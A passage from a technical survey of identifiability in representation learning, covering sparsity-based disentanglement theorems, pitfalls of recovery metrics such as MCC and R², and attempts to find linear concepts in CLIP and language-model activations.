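To predict B, the second model has to compute hue as Ẑ₂ − Ẑ₁, so B is connected to both factors. This gives the second model five connections instead of the true model's four, so a training method that penalises connections will select the true model.

A learned factor "moves" a true factor if varying the learned factor alone changes the true one. Here Ẑ₁ moves hue as well as elongation, because raising Ẑ₁ while Ẑ₂ stays fixed lowers the hue. A learned factor must have the connections of every true factor it moves, so mixing in another true factor adds connections unless the learned factor already has all of that factor's connections.

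This happens if we remove instrument B. Elongation then affects A and C, while hue affects only C. Both models need three connections, so the penalty is the same for each. The learned hue may therefore contain elongation, but the learned elongation can't contain hue, because A would then need a second connection. In general, the learned version of one factor can contain a second factor only if the second affects everything the first affects. The rule for classes was the reverse, because a learned concept there needed the links of every concept it contained.

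The penalty can fail even with all three instruments. If C simply adds elongation and hue, its reading equals Ẑ₂, so the second model needs only one connection for C and both models have four connections. The theorems below exclude such coincidences by assuming that the effects of the factors vary. For C, this means that the direction of the sensitivity vector (∂C/∂Z₁, ∂C/∂Z₂) must differ between at least two points. For a sum, the vector is (1, 1) everywhere. If C = Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₂³, the vector is (1, 1 + 3Z₂²), which changes direction as the hue changes.

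### Sparse effects of actions and past states

*Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) applies this principle to sequences, where the connections run from observed actions and past factors to present factors. Its theorem covers only certain distributions, such as Gaussians with a fixed variance. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction.

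The running example is a video of a tree, a robot and a ball, whose horizontal positions are the latent factors. Someone steers the robot by applying torque to its wheels. The learner sees the frames and the torque but doesn't know the positions or which of them the torque affects.

Let p be the density of the true factors given the past and the action a, and let p̂ be the same for the learned factors. If both models fit the data, then

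∂² log p̂ / ∂ẑ_j ∂a = Σ_i (∂z_i/∂ẑ_j) · ∂² log p / ∂z_i ∂a.

The term from the unknown mixing function doesn't depend on the action, so it drops out, as in the argument about time segments. A true factor contributes to the sum only if the action affects it and changing ẑ_j changes it. Unless these contributions cancel, a learned factor must therefore be connected to every action that affects any true factor it changes, as with the instruments.

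The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The mixing function is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- Given the past and the actions, the factors at any one time are independent of each other.
- The influence of the actions or past states varies enough.
- The learned model matches the distribution of the data and has no more connections than the true model.

The result is an entanglement graph, which shows which learned factors may move which true ones. If the torque affects only the robot, the graph is:

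| True position | Learned factors that may move it |
|---|---|
| Tree | All three |
| Robot | The learned robot factor only |
| Ball | All three |

One learned factor therefore measures the robot's position, up to an invertible function. Changing this factor may still shift the tree and the ball, so in Shu and colleagues' terms, it is consistent with the robot's position but may not be restricted to it.

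This remaining mixture can occur. If the positions of the tree and the ball are independent standard Gaussians that don't depend on the past, a model can rotate them by an angle that depends on the robot's position, as with the complement rule for paired views. The torque doesn't affect the rotated pair, so neither the data nor the penalty can rule out the rotation.

Past states can separate more factors. In the next table, a 1 means that the position in the column affects the position in the row one step later. The robot can bump into the tree, and the ball can bounce off both.

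| | Tree before | Robot before | Ball before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree now | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot now | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball now | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With connections through time, a learned factor can move another factor only if it shares all of that factor's incoming and outgoing connections. The learned robot factor can't move the tree, because the tree affects the tree's later position but the robot doesn't. The learned tree factor can't move the robot, because the robot's past position affects the robot but not the tree. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so the graph separates all three positions without any actions.

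Now suppose the robot chases the ball, which adds a 1 to the second row. The past positions of all three objects then affect both the robot and the ball, and the robot and the ball each affect the same two positions at the next step, their own and each other's. Because the robot and the ball have identical connections, they may stay mixed, while the tree remains separate.

Lachapelle and colleagues show that the two kinds of connection can be combined. If the learner also sees the torque, the learned ball factor can no longer move the robot, because the torque affects the robot but not the ball. The learned robot factor may still move the ball. To separate them completely, the learner would need a second action that affects the ball but not the robot.

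Every factor is separated from the rest if no other factor shares all of its connections, counting those from actions, from the past and to the future. This holds, for example, if every factor depends on its own past and no two factors influence each other in both directions.

Actions can also separate factors when each action affects more than one. Suppose there are three factors and three actions, and each action affects a different pair of factors. Each factor then responds to a different pair of actions, which is enough to separate all three. The actions can also be interventions with unknown targets, since the method learns the targets along with the factors. Without connections through time, however, the factors must be independent within each intervention. Many theorems about interventions let the factors influence one another but require each intervention to target a single factor.

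The assumption about varying influence is essential, because a penalty on connections can otherwise favour a false model. Suppose hue and lighting change over time as follows:

hue_t = 0.5 · hue_{t−1} + 0.3 · lighting_{t−1} + noise
lighting_t = 0.3 · hue_{t−1} + 0.5 · lighting_{t−1} + noise

This model has four connections, and its noise terms are independent Gaussians with equal variance. But the sum of hue and lighting is 0.8 times its previous value plus noise, and their difference is 0.2 times its previous value plus noise. A model that uses the sum and difference as its factors fits equally well with two connections, so the penalty selects it. Lachapelle and colleagues give a general version of this example, which their theorem excludes because the influence of the past is the same at every point. The three-action design fails for a similar reason if each action shifts its two factors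 in a fixed ratio.

Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien tested their predictions on simulated sequences with ten factors and 20 observed variables, using a randomly initialised neural network as the mixing function. They chose four graphs that should leave some factors mixed, two with connections through time and two with five actions. They used linear regression to predict each true factor, first from all the learned factors and then from only those that the theory allows it to depend on. On the first graph with connections through time, without a limit on connections, the average correlation between predicted and true values was 0.98 using all the learned factors but 0.70 using only the allowed ones. With the limit, both averages were 1.0, so including the other learned factors did not improve the predictions.

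On all four graphs, the MCC stayed clearly below these correlations, as it should if some factors are still mixed. The results match the theory closely, but the conditions were favourable because the learned model had the same Gaussian form as the simulated data and the researchers set the limit on connections to the true number, which a user would not know.

### The factors behind groups of observed variables

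A collection of unrelated photographs has no actions or history, but its factors are still connected to the observed variables, as with the three instruments. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what these connections alone can reveal. Dictionary learning explains data as combinations of reusable components, usually by adding them, and the paper extends it to nonlinear combinations.

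The main theorem assumes the following:

- The mixing function f is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The factors have a positive density everywhere. They may depend on one another.
- The sensitivities of each observed variable vary enough. If five factors affect a variable, there must be five points at which its sensitivities to them are linearly independent.
- The learned model matches the distribution of the data, has no more connections than the true model, and does not cancel a genuine connection everywhere.

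If f is linear, its sensitivities are the same at every point, so the third condition fails as soon as one variable depends on two factors. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most ordinary dictionary learning. The cancellation condition applies to the learned model as well as the data, so a user can't check it in advance. Zheng and colleagues compare it to faithfulness, the common assumption in causal research that real dependencies do not cancel out by coincidence.

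Take any two groups of observed variables. Some factors affect both groups (the intersection), and some affect exactly one of them (the symmetric difference). The complement is the set of factors that affect one particular group and not the other. The theorem makes three claims about which learned factors cannot move which true ones:

| True factors | Learned factors that cannot move them |
|---|---|
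| Those behind both groups | Those behind only one group |
| Those behind only one group | Those behind both groups |
| Those behind only the first group | Those behind only the second, and vice versa |

The theory also recovers the pattern of connections, up to the order of the factors.

The first and third claims follow from the rule about connections. If changing a learned factor changes a true factor that lies behind both groups, the learned factor must have the true factor's connections to both groups, so it must also lie behind both. The same reasoning separates the factors that belong only to the first group from those that belong only to the second.

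The second claim does not follow, and instruments A and C give a counterexample. Let A = Z₁ and C = Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₂³, where Z₁ is elongation and Z₂ is hue. Elongation affects both instruments, and hue affects only C. The second claim implies that changing the learned elongation can't change hue. But the model with Ẑ₁ = Z₁ and Ẑ₂ = Z₁ + Z₂ fits the data with the same three connections and meets all the other conditions. In this model hue is Ẑ₂ − Ẑ₁, so changing the learned elongation Ẑ₁ alone changes hue.

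At this step, the proof treats the factors behind both groups as independent of the others, although the theorem does not assume independence. If both models had to have independent factors, hue would be recoverable in this example because it is the only factor left over. Two or more leftover factors could still mix, as under the complement rule.

### One region of the Venn diagram

The sets of factors behind three groups of variables form a Venn diagram with seven regions. Zheng and colleagues draw it for three single variables, but no smooth invertible function maps seven factors to three numbers. So if every region contains a factor, the circles must stand for larger groups of variables.

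Suppose the groups are a patient's blood tests, heart tests and lung tests. Age affects tests in all three groups and is the only factor that does, so it occupies the central region. Two comparisons isolate it:

| Comparison | Regions whose learned factors cannot move age |
|---|---|
| Blood tests and heart tests | Blood only; heart only; blood and lung; heart and lung |
| Blood tests and lung tests | Blood only; lung only; blood and heart; heart and lung |

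Together, the comparisons rule out all six other regions, so age is a function of the learned age factor alone. This argument depends only on the first claim, which is sound.

The theorem's basic conclusion, that a true factor does not depend on a particular learned factor, is weaker than block identification because the true factor may still mix in others. To show that a region is block-identified, we have to rule out dependence on every learned factor outside it, as the two comparisons do for age. The true factors in the region are then a function of their learned counterparts alone, and this function is invertible because the overall map between the models is invertible.

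The paper's main text works through a region that is harder to isolate, which contains the factors shared by the first two groups but not the third. Suppose body weight affects blood and heart tests but not lung tests. Comparing blood tests with heart tests rules out the learned factors behind only one of these groups. Zheng and colleagues then compare the pooled blood and heart tests with the lung tests. This rules out factors behind only the lung tests, but ruling out age requires the second claim.

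If every test that responds to weight also responds to age, the learned weight may contain age. A blood test that responds to weight but not to age would prevent this, because mixing age into the learned weight would add a connection between that test and age. Whether two factors can mix this way depends on whether one of them affects every variable that the other affects, which the regions of the diagram do not always show.

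The same gap weakens the paper's condition for recovering all factors individually, called sufficient diversity. Each factor must meet one of three alternatives. The first, from earlier work on sparse connections, requires a set of observed variables whose only shared factor is that one. Equivalently, no other factor affects everything it affects. The two new alternatives require less, and compare the factors behind one variable with those behind others. Hue satisfies both in the example with instruments A and C, yet the recovered hue can still be mixed with elongation. Without independence, only the older alternative supports recovery of single factors.

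### When every factor affects every pixel

In a photograph, nearly everything may affect nearly every pixel. If the connections are completely dense, every group of pixels depends on the same factors. For any two groups, the intersection of their factor sets then contains all the factors, and the symmetric difference and both complements are empty. The theorem then guarantees recovery of all the factors only as a single block, which any well-fitted invertible model already achieves.

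This case is more likely because a factor counts as connected to a pixel if it affects that pixel in at least one possible picture. In a single picture, a ball's hue affects only the pixels that show the ball, but if the ball can be anywhere in the frame, hue is connected to every pixel.

Zheng and colleagues reply that they favor sparse connections during training but don't assume them in the data. The data must instead have diversity, meaning that different factors affect different sets of variables. They say a single differing connection can be enough variation, even if the structure is otherwise almost fully connected.

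Ten factors and 1,000 pixels have 10,000 possible connections. Suppose each factor affects every pixel except one, and that pixel is different for each factor. Then no factor affects everything that another does, so all ten can separate even though 99.9% of the connections are present. If only one connection is missing, the factor that lacks it stays out of the learned versions of the other nine, but its own learned version may contain any of them.

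The reply doesn't help if every factor affects every pixel, or if only a few connections are missing and they are hard to detect. Detecting a missing connection during training requires distinguishing a factor that never affects a pixel from one that affects it slightly, which is probably difficult with limited data.

The paper's simulations use three to five factors, 10,000 samples and a variational autoencoder with a penalty on connections. Fully dense data serves as a baseline. The table gives average MCC scores.

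| Factors | Dense data | Diverse data, no penalty | Diverse data, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The penalty raises scores by 0.11 to 0.15 on diverse data, which supports the theory. But even without a penalty, scores are much higher on diverse data than on dense data, so something else helps too, perhaps because a function with fewer connections is easier to learn. The Hessian penalty, an existing alternative, discourages factors from altering one another's effects. It has no guarantee in this setting, but its scores were almost as good, at 0.83, 0.84 and 0.78. Adding noise to the observations lowered the main method's scores by about 0.01 or less.

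Zheng and colleagues also tested the three claims about groups directly. They split the observed variables into two groups and measured how well the learned factors of one region predicted the true factors of another. In every case, R² was much lower than it was between all the learned and all the true factors. This was true even for the second claim, whose proof has a gap. One possible reason is that variational autoencoders usually favour independent coordinates, which may supply part of the missing assumption.

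The image experiments added the penalty to three existing methods: FactorVAE (a variational autoencoder), EncDiff (a diffusion model) and DisCo (which uses a generative adversarial network). The penalty was on the total size of the sensitivities, which is easier to optimise than the number of connections used in the theorem. The table shows DCI disentanglement before and after adding the penalty, averaged over three random seeds.

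| Method | Shapes3D | Cars3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.484 → 0.575 | 0.135 → 0.144 | 0.345 → 0.384 |
| EncDiff | 0.901 → 0.947 | 0.250 → 0.256 | 0.676 → 0.667 |
| DisCo | 0.710 → 0.712 | 0.319 → 0.320 | 0.306 → 0.324 |

Eight of the nine average DCI scores rose, but every rise was smaller than the standard deviation of at least one of the two scores compared. With only three seeds, the evidence for any single dataset is weak, although the direction is fairly consistent. Penalising the size of the factors' values, as sparse autoencoders do, lowered seven of the nine averages. DCI measures how well single factors are separated, so these image results don't show whether a model recovered a region of the Venn diagram as a block.

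## How partial recovery is scored and how the scores mislead

An encoder has recovered only hue if its output contains hue and no other factor, such as lighting. A high R² for hue supports only the claim that hue is present, since an encoder that copies the whole image can also score 1. To check that the other factors are absent, researchers usually look for an R² near zero on each of them. This works if those factors are independent of hue, but otherwise even a perfect encoder fails the test.

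### Leakage and dependence can look alike

Imagine that the photographer tends to use a brighter lamp for redder objects. Hue H and lighting L are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then

L = 0.8H + 0.6E,

where E has variance 1 and is independent of hue. If an encoder outputs exactly H, the best prediction of lighting from its output is 0.8H, which accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance. Lighting therefore gets an R² of 0.64 although none of it has leaked. With independent factors, the same score would indicate a serious leak.

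We can separate the two cases by subtracting the part of lighting that hue predicts and trying to predict the residual, L − 0.8H. The table shows R² for three encoders.

| Encoder's output | Hue | Lighting | Residual, from the output | Residual, from the output and true hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| H + ½L | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 1 |
| H and L separately | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

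The output H + ½L leaks lighting, but on its own it predicts only 4% of the residual's variance, because variation in hue hides most of the leak. Anyone who also knows the hue can subtract it and recover the lighting exactly, so the regression should include the true hue as an input. That version detects a leak but doesn't measure its size, since H + 0.01L would also score 1. The scores with and without hue as an input are therefore both worth reporting.

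If lighting depends nonlinearly on hue, the residual has to be computed with a flexible regression. A linear regression would leave some of hue's influence in the residual, making an encoder appear to leak even when it doesn't.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a score called T-MEX in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*. For each true factor and each learned output, a statistical test checks whether the two are still dependent given all the other true factors. The score is the number of test results that disagree with the pattern the theorem predicts, so 0 is best. For example, if an output block should contain two of six factors, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and detects 90% of real dependences, a perfect encoder has an expected score of at most 4 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.4. This bound assumes a separate sample for each test. A tiny leak counts as much as a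 large one, and with little data the tests may miss both.

With a simulator, we can test this more directly by changing the lamp, keeping the object the same, and checking whether the encoder's output changes. The new pictures should still resemble the training data. If hue is 2 and the simulator sets lighting to −2, lighting is six standard deviations from the value that hue predicts. Such a picture almost never occurs in training, so we learn little about ordinary pictures from the encoder's response to it.

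Yao and colleagues handled dependent factors in the appendix to their multi-view paper by computing a baseline. They regressed each style factor on the true content (factors 1 and 2) and obtained R² values of 0.32, 0.65, 0.58 and 0.71 for factors 3 to 6. They report that the encoder's scores were highly similar and conclude that it recovered the content block. The comparison is sound because an output with all the content and nothing else should predict style exactly as well as the content does. A linear baseline is enough here because the factors are Gaussian. But the scores could also match if the output had lost some content and kept some extra style information, since the first would lower the score and the second would raise it. Yao and colleagues made this comparison only for the block that all four views share.

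### Correlation and omitted factors distort other scores

Correlation between the factors also affects the MCC. An encoder with outputs H + ½L and L + ½H has an MCC of 0.89 if hue and lighting are independent and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.8, although it mixes them in the same way. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) derives a formula in which the MCC of a linear mixture approaches 1 as the correlation does. Some mixtures are exceptions. For the 45° rotation, the MCC falls from 0.71 with independent factors to 0.63 at a correlation of 0.8, because one output is the difference between the factors and becomes less correlated with either.

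This makes some published scores hard to interpret. In Yao and colleagues' simulation, the MCC for the two factors common to all four views was 0.79 with independent factors and 0.94 with dependent ones, though the MCC for several other blocks was lower with dependent factors. They interpret the high scores as a sign of stronger recovery than the theorem guarantees, but correlation between the factors may account for part of those scores.

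Joshi and colleagues built their encoders from formulas instead of training them, so poor training can't explain a misleading score. R² was the most reliable of the common scores when the latent concepts were correlated, although it can't detect linear mixing.

A single average score can mislead when an encoder recovers only some of the factors. An encoder that keeps two of ten independent factors perfectly has an average R² of about 0.2, even if those two are the only ones needed. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, an encoder that kept only one factor still had an MCC of 1, because MCC is computed only over matched pairs. Readers can't tell from either number which factors the encoder kept, so each factor needs its own score.

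### When the assumed block size is wrong

The basic multi-view theorem assumes that the user knows how many factors the views share. If they share elongation and hue but the encoder has only one output, the loss is zero whether that output is the percentile of elongation, of hue, or of any smooth blend of the two. The argument that rules out lighting still applies, so the output contains only content, but not all of it. The loss doesn't determine which part the encoder keeps, so two training runs may keep different parts.

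If the views share only hue and the encoder has two outputs, the problem is reversed, and the entropy term adds lighting to the representation. Two outputs that depend only on hue trace a curve in the unit square, so their differential entropy is −∞ and the loss is infinite. Outputting the percentiles of hue and lighting, which are independent in this example, gives a loss of only 0.33. R² for hue can still be 1, so a score for hue alone doesn't reveal that lighting was added.

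Yao and colleagues use a similar argument in their proof for unknown block sizes. If a mask selects too many coordinates, it must include something the views don't share, so the views can't align. A user could in principle raise the assumed block size until the alignment error rises above zero. With real data the error is never exactly zero, so the user has to judge where to set the cutoff.

Their experiment on Causal3DIdent varied the mismatch between assumed and true size, although this was not its purpose. They list a single encoding size of eight, while the content ranged from most of the eleven factors down to the object's class alone. The scores for the object's hue are hard to reconcile with a clean block:

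| What the three images shared | R² for class | R² for the object's hue |
|---|---|---|
| Class and all hues | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Class only | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Hue scored higher when it was style than when it was content. Yao and colleagues say style factors can be predicted because they depend on class. But both representations contain the class, so each should predict hue at least as well as class alone does, which means class can account for only about 0.07 of the score. The rest may come from hue information encoded in the spare outputs, or the regression may have worked less well on one representation than on the other. Varying the encoding size on the same data would be a better test.

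Adding outputs also changes the scores, even when the outputs carry the same information about the factors. Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several outputs in a way that still allowed it to be fully recovered. The MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many outputs as factors to about 0.65 with ten times as many. For an encoder that mixed the factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many outputs as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. This makes the scores a poor way to compare models with different numbers of outputs.

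### Finite data and imperfect training

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems assume an exact optimum that is almost impossible to reach in practice, partly because they can only estimate the entropy term. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* similarly assumes that the learned model matches the data distribution, which maximum likelihood achieves only in the large-sample limit.

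When the loss on paired views is small but not zero, the small alignment error limits how much the encoder's output can change with lighting, so on average little information about lighting leaks into the output. For example, if an encoder outputs the percentile of a blend of 90% hue and 10% lighting, the loss is between 0.03 and 0.04, and the R² for predicting lighting from the output is about 0.01.

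A small loss doesn't guarantee that the output contains all of the content. The folded encoder from the discussion of paired views gives two different hues the same value, and the theorem excludes it only because it has a sharp corner. Rounding the corner slightly makes the encoder smooth, and its loss can be as close to zero as we like. But it still gives the two hues in almost every such pair the same value, and R² for hue is zero. A guarantee for imperfect training would need a further restriction, such as a limit on how sharply the encoder can bend.

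Small evaluation samples can also inflate the MCC, because it uses the best match for each factor and some outputs match well by chance. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when the number of outputs m was half the number of samples n, though that figure isn't typical of larger samples. Their approximation for noise, √(2 ln m / n), gives about 0.24 for 4,096 outputs and 300 samples. Even that could look like weak recovery, so they recommend reporting a random encoder's score alongside the real one.

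### When the assumptions are only approximately true

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, ask what survives if the mixing function slightly violates its assumptions. They assume independent, non-Gaussian factors and a mixing function close to a local isometry, which preserves distances between neighbouring points. Their measure Θ averages how far the derivative of f and its inverse are from a rotation. Among the models that fit the data, they choose the one closest to a local isometry and then apply linear ICA. If Θ is small enough, the result satisfies

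MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ².

Halving Θ cuts the bound on the shortfall to a quarter. A bound of the same form holds for mixing that is nearly linear. The constant C does not depend on f but does depend on the unknown factor distribution, so users can't calculate the bound's numerical value. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and exact independence, and the optimisation is difficult in practice.

Other identifiability results have no such tolerance. If the factors are Gaussian and the mixing function is piecewise linear, a theorem guarantees recovery up to a linear map. But piecewise-linear functions can approximate a rotation whose angle changes with distance from the centre, and this rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged. Buchholz and Schölkopf generated data with such an approximation and started a variational autoencoder at the true encoder and decoder. Training moved it away from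 them to a simpler, orthogonal transformation. The theorem still held, but the signal in the data was too weak to overcome the model's bias towards simple functions.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study a different violation in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*. Earlier theorems divide the observations into three groups and require the groups to be independent given the latent factors. In a chest X-ray, the patient's breathing affects several regions of the image, so these regions can remain dependent given the state of the disease. If the violation is small enough, their theorem shows that the latent factors can be recovered exactly, as a block. For larger violations, it bounds the error by a multiple of the violation's size. They leave approximate recovery of single factors for future work.

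The exact result probably applies less widely than it sounds, because it requires a minimum gap between the probability densities that different latent states give to the same measurement. Neighbouring values of a continuous factor normally give almost equal densities, so there is no such gap. The exact result therefore seems to suit factors with separate levels, and the error bound is more relevant to continuous ones.

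### Checks without the true factors

Almost all recovery scores reported so far come from simulations, renderings or controlled images with known factors. Some checks are still possible with ordinary photographs. New pairs showing the same object under different lamps can reveal, without labels, whether the output responds to lighting. A few labelled pictures can show whether it contains information about hue.

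Labels can also help test for leakage, but only of the labelled factors. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They confirmed that linear classifiers trained on a language model's activations each detected their own concept and performed at chance on the others. They also examined features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations using a few active features at a time. Most features were sensitive to only one concept, yet changing a feature often affected several concepts in the model's output. A good prediction score therefore doesn't show that an edit will be selective.

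Another check is to train the model several times from different random starting points and compare the results, allowing only the differences that the guarantee permits. Two recovered versions of the same block should predict each other through a flexible regression, while two versions of one concept's evaluation map should agree up to scale and shift. Any further disagreement shows that at least one run failed or that the assumptions did not determine the answer.

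Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence, because every run shares the same data, objective and built-in biases. If a filter for warmth also tends to select sharp pictures, every run can learn the same blend of warmth and sharpness. A penalty on connections can select the same false factors each time, and encoders that all output the same constant agree perfectly. In Buchholz and Schölkopf's example, training moved away from the true solution even when it started there. Runs from other starting points would probably also reach simple solutions, which could agree with one another up to a rotation and all be wrong.

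## Applying partial guarantees to the activations of trained networks

The theorems so far concern the factors that generated the data. Someone who studies a trained network wants to know which variables its activations (the numbers it computes internally for each input) represent. These variables can differ from the generating factors. A network trained to name shapes may discard lighting, even if the right pairs of pictures would identify it. The network may also compute quantities that had no part in producing the picture, such as how likely people are to call the object a vase.

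### The assumption that connects activations to latent factors

Let v(x) be the vector of activations at some layer for input x. The usual way to apply the theorems to a network is to assume that

v(x) = L f⁻¹(x) + b,

where L is a fixed matrix that loses no information. Suppose a layer has v₁ = hue + lighting and v₂ = hue − lighting. Warmth, which was 0.6 hue + 0.4 lighting, then equals 0.5v₁ + 0.1v₂, so a linear probe (a linear regression or classifier trained on the activations) can read it exactly. If the layer held hue and the cube of lighting instead, it would contain the same information, but no weighted sum would equal warmth.

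*Learning Interpretable Concepts* makes this assumption for language models because their training data are diverse enough, it argues, to roughly satisfy its theorem's conditions. The argument is informal. The theorem covers models that reproduce a set of datasets filtered with Gaussian noise, while language models learn to predict the next word.

The assumption that a concept is linear can be false for a trained network, because the network's coordinates are already fixed. The assumption was weak in the theorem because we could choose latent coordinates that made the concept linear.

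We could avoid the problem by letting Z be the activations, since the theory doesn't require Z to be the mechanism that produced the data. The assumption then holds by definition, but finding a concept in Z tells us only about the network. For language models, Rajendran and colleagues take Z to be the activations of all the layers together. But later activations are functions of earlier ones, so these vectors lie on a lower-dimensional surface in the latent space, while the theorem assumes a probability density over the whole space.

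Theory supports linearity best at the final layer. A language model scores each possible next word w by the inner product of its final activations with a vector u_w, and differences between scores determine the ratios of the words' probabilities. If two models make the same predictions, then

⟨v(x), u_w − u₀⟩ = ⟨v′(x), u′_w − u′₀⟩

for every text x and word w, where u₀ belongs to a reference word. With a varied enough vocabulary, v and v′ must be linearly related, a result that Roeder and colleagues (2021) developed. But this only shows that the two networks match each other. Neither has to be linear in the factors behind the text, and the argument doesn't apply to earlier layers.

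*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites research suggesting that some features of language models are irreducibly nonlinear.

### Concept values in two image–caption models

Rajendran and colleagues looked for linear concepts in CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. Captions act somewhat like filters, since the images captioned "a red flower" form a conditional dataset for two concepts. They computed activations for the rendered scenes of 3D Shapes with two pretrained CLIP models, one built on a vision transformer and the other on a residual network. For each factor, they trained a classifier to separate every pair of values, averaged the classifiers' directions, and measured held-out images along the average. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for each shape.

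| Model | Cube | Cylinder | Ball | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 8.2 ± 1.4 | 2.9 ± 1.6 | −3.6 ± 1.6 | −11.8 ± 3.1 |
| Residual network | 6.9 ± 0.9 | 2.9 ± 0.9 | −1.2 ± 0.7 | −5.5 ± 1.7 |

The images cluster by shape, and the values from the two models have a correlation of 0.95. Both models put the shapes in the same order, although the labels did not specify an order. The relation is only roughly linear, because the gaps between shapes widen in the first model and stay nearly equal in the second.

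The other factors fit less well. Correlations between the models were 0.83 to 0.86 for the three hues, −0.70 for the orientation of the scene (the sign doesn't matter) and 0.53 for the object's scale. In both models, though, the average value for scale falls steadily as the object grows, with little spread at each size. Those published averages imply a correlation of about 0.8 or more, so either they or the 0.53 may be wrong.

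For orientation, the recovered value follows the size of the angle but not its direction, so scenes turned 30° left and 30° right receive similar values. The averaging step could have caused this, so the result doesn't prove that CLIP fails to represent the direction of the turn. Hue also doesn't fit on one line. In the vision transformer, the recovered values average −2.8 for a floor hue of 0.6 on the colour wheel and −3.2 for a hue of 0.9. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that representing colour takes at least two numbers.

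They state that these observations "do not explain the behavior of CLIP models", because CLIP's training objective doesn't directly match their theory. The test also used labels for every factor, so it shows only that some concepts are approximately linear in CLIP's activations.

### Steering a language model towards true answers

The same researchers applied their theory to LLaMA 7B, an early open language model, in a test that is now mainly of historical interest. They started from Inference-Time Intervention, a method by Li and colleagues that adds a fixed vector to some of the model's activations while it answers. The vector is the average difference between the activations for true and false answers to the same questions. If the answers in each pair also differ in various ways unrelated to truth, those differences should average out.

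Rajendran and colleagues replaced the plain average with one that gives more weight to pairs whose questions resemble the current question. They call this a steering matrix, because multiplying one precomputed matrix by a numerical summary of the question gives the vector to add. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* reports these results on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. KL divergence measures how far the model's next-word probabilities moved from their original values.

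| Added to the activations | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Steering matrices | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The last gain, 0.7 percentage points, is about six of the 817 questions. The conference version gives a spread of 2 points for steering matrices over three seeds, so the gain could be due to chance. Steering matrices also changed the model's outputs more, so some of the improvement may come from the larger change rather than from a better direction.

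The experiment assumes, but doesn't test, the linear link between activations and factors. Li and colleagues had noticed that after they removed the best direction for truth, a second probe at right angles to it could still distinguish true answers from false ones. Rajendran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that truth has several dimensions. However, a one-dimensional concept could give the same result if other activations are correlated with it.

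### Isolating concepts with differences between texts

Researchers often look for concepts in activations with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions called features. The dictionary usually has far more features than the activations have dimensions. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, but the standard method does not guarantee this.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, obtain a guarantee by working with differences. They assume that v = Bc, where c lists every concept the model represents. There may be far more concepts than activations, in which case nobody can invert B. But subtracting the activations of two texts gives

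ṽ − v = Σ_{k∈V} B_k (c̃_k − c_k),

where B_k is column k of B and V is the set of concepts that change in at least one pair. Concepts outside V cancel, however many there are. In the paper's example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame". The adjective of taste, the colour and the texture change, while the shape and the object cancel.

Their autoencoder maps each difference linearly to |V| numbers and back again, with a limit on how many of these numbers are nonzero on average. The theorem says that the numbers equal the true concept changes, up to order and scale, under these assumptions:

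- The activations are linear in the concepts.
- The columns B_k for the concepts in V are linearly independent, so V can't contain more concepts than there are activations.
- The changes point in enough directions to span all of V.
- For each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed together change every other concept in V.
- The sizes of the changes follow a continuous distribution.
- The limit equals the true average number of changes per pair.

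Reconstruction alone recovers the changes up to an invertible linear map. The sparsity limit then rules out maps that mix the concepts. For example, if half of the pairs change only the language and half change only the grammatical gender, each pair has one nonzero true coordinate. The sum and difference of the two coordinates would both be nonzero in every pair.

The guarantee also identifies the columns B_k up to scale, so adding one of them to the activations should change one concept. It doesn't identify the level of a concept in a single text, because the concepts outside V no longer cancel. The theorem for filtered data is almost the reverse, since it supports reading a concept but not editing it.

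The continuity assumption matters because many of the concepts tested are switches. Suppose every change of language or gender has size 1. A false model can use the coordinates "language minus gender" and "gender":

| What changes | Share of pairs | Nonzero numbers, true model | Nonzero numbers, false model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Gender only | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 40% | 2 | 1 |
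| Average | | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The false model reconstructs every difference and is sparser than the true one, but its second direction changes language and gender together. This example violates only the continuity assumption. Real changes vary somewhat in size, which may help, but the theorem doesn't rule out false models like this one when the changes are nearly constant.

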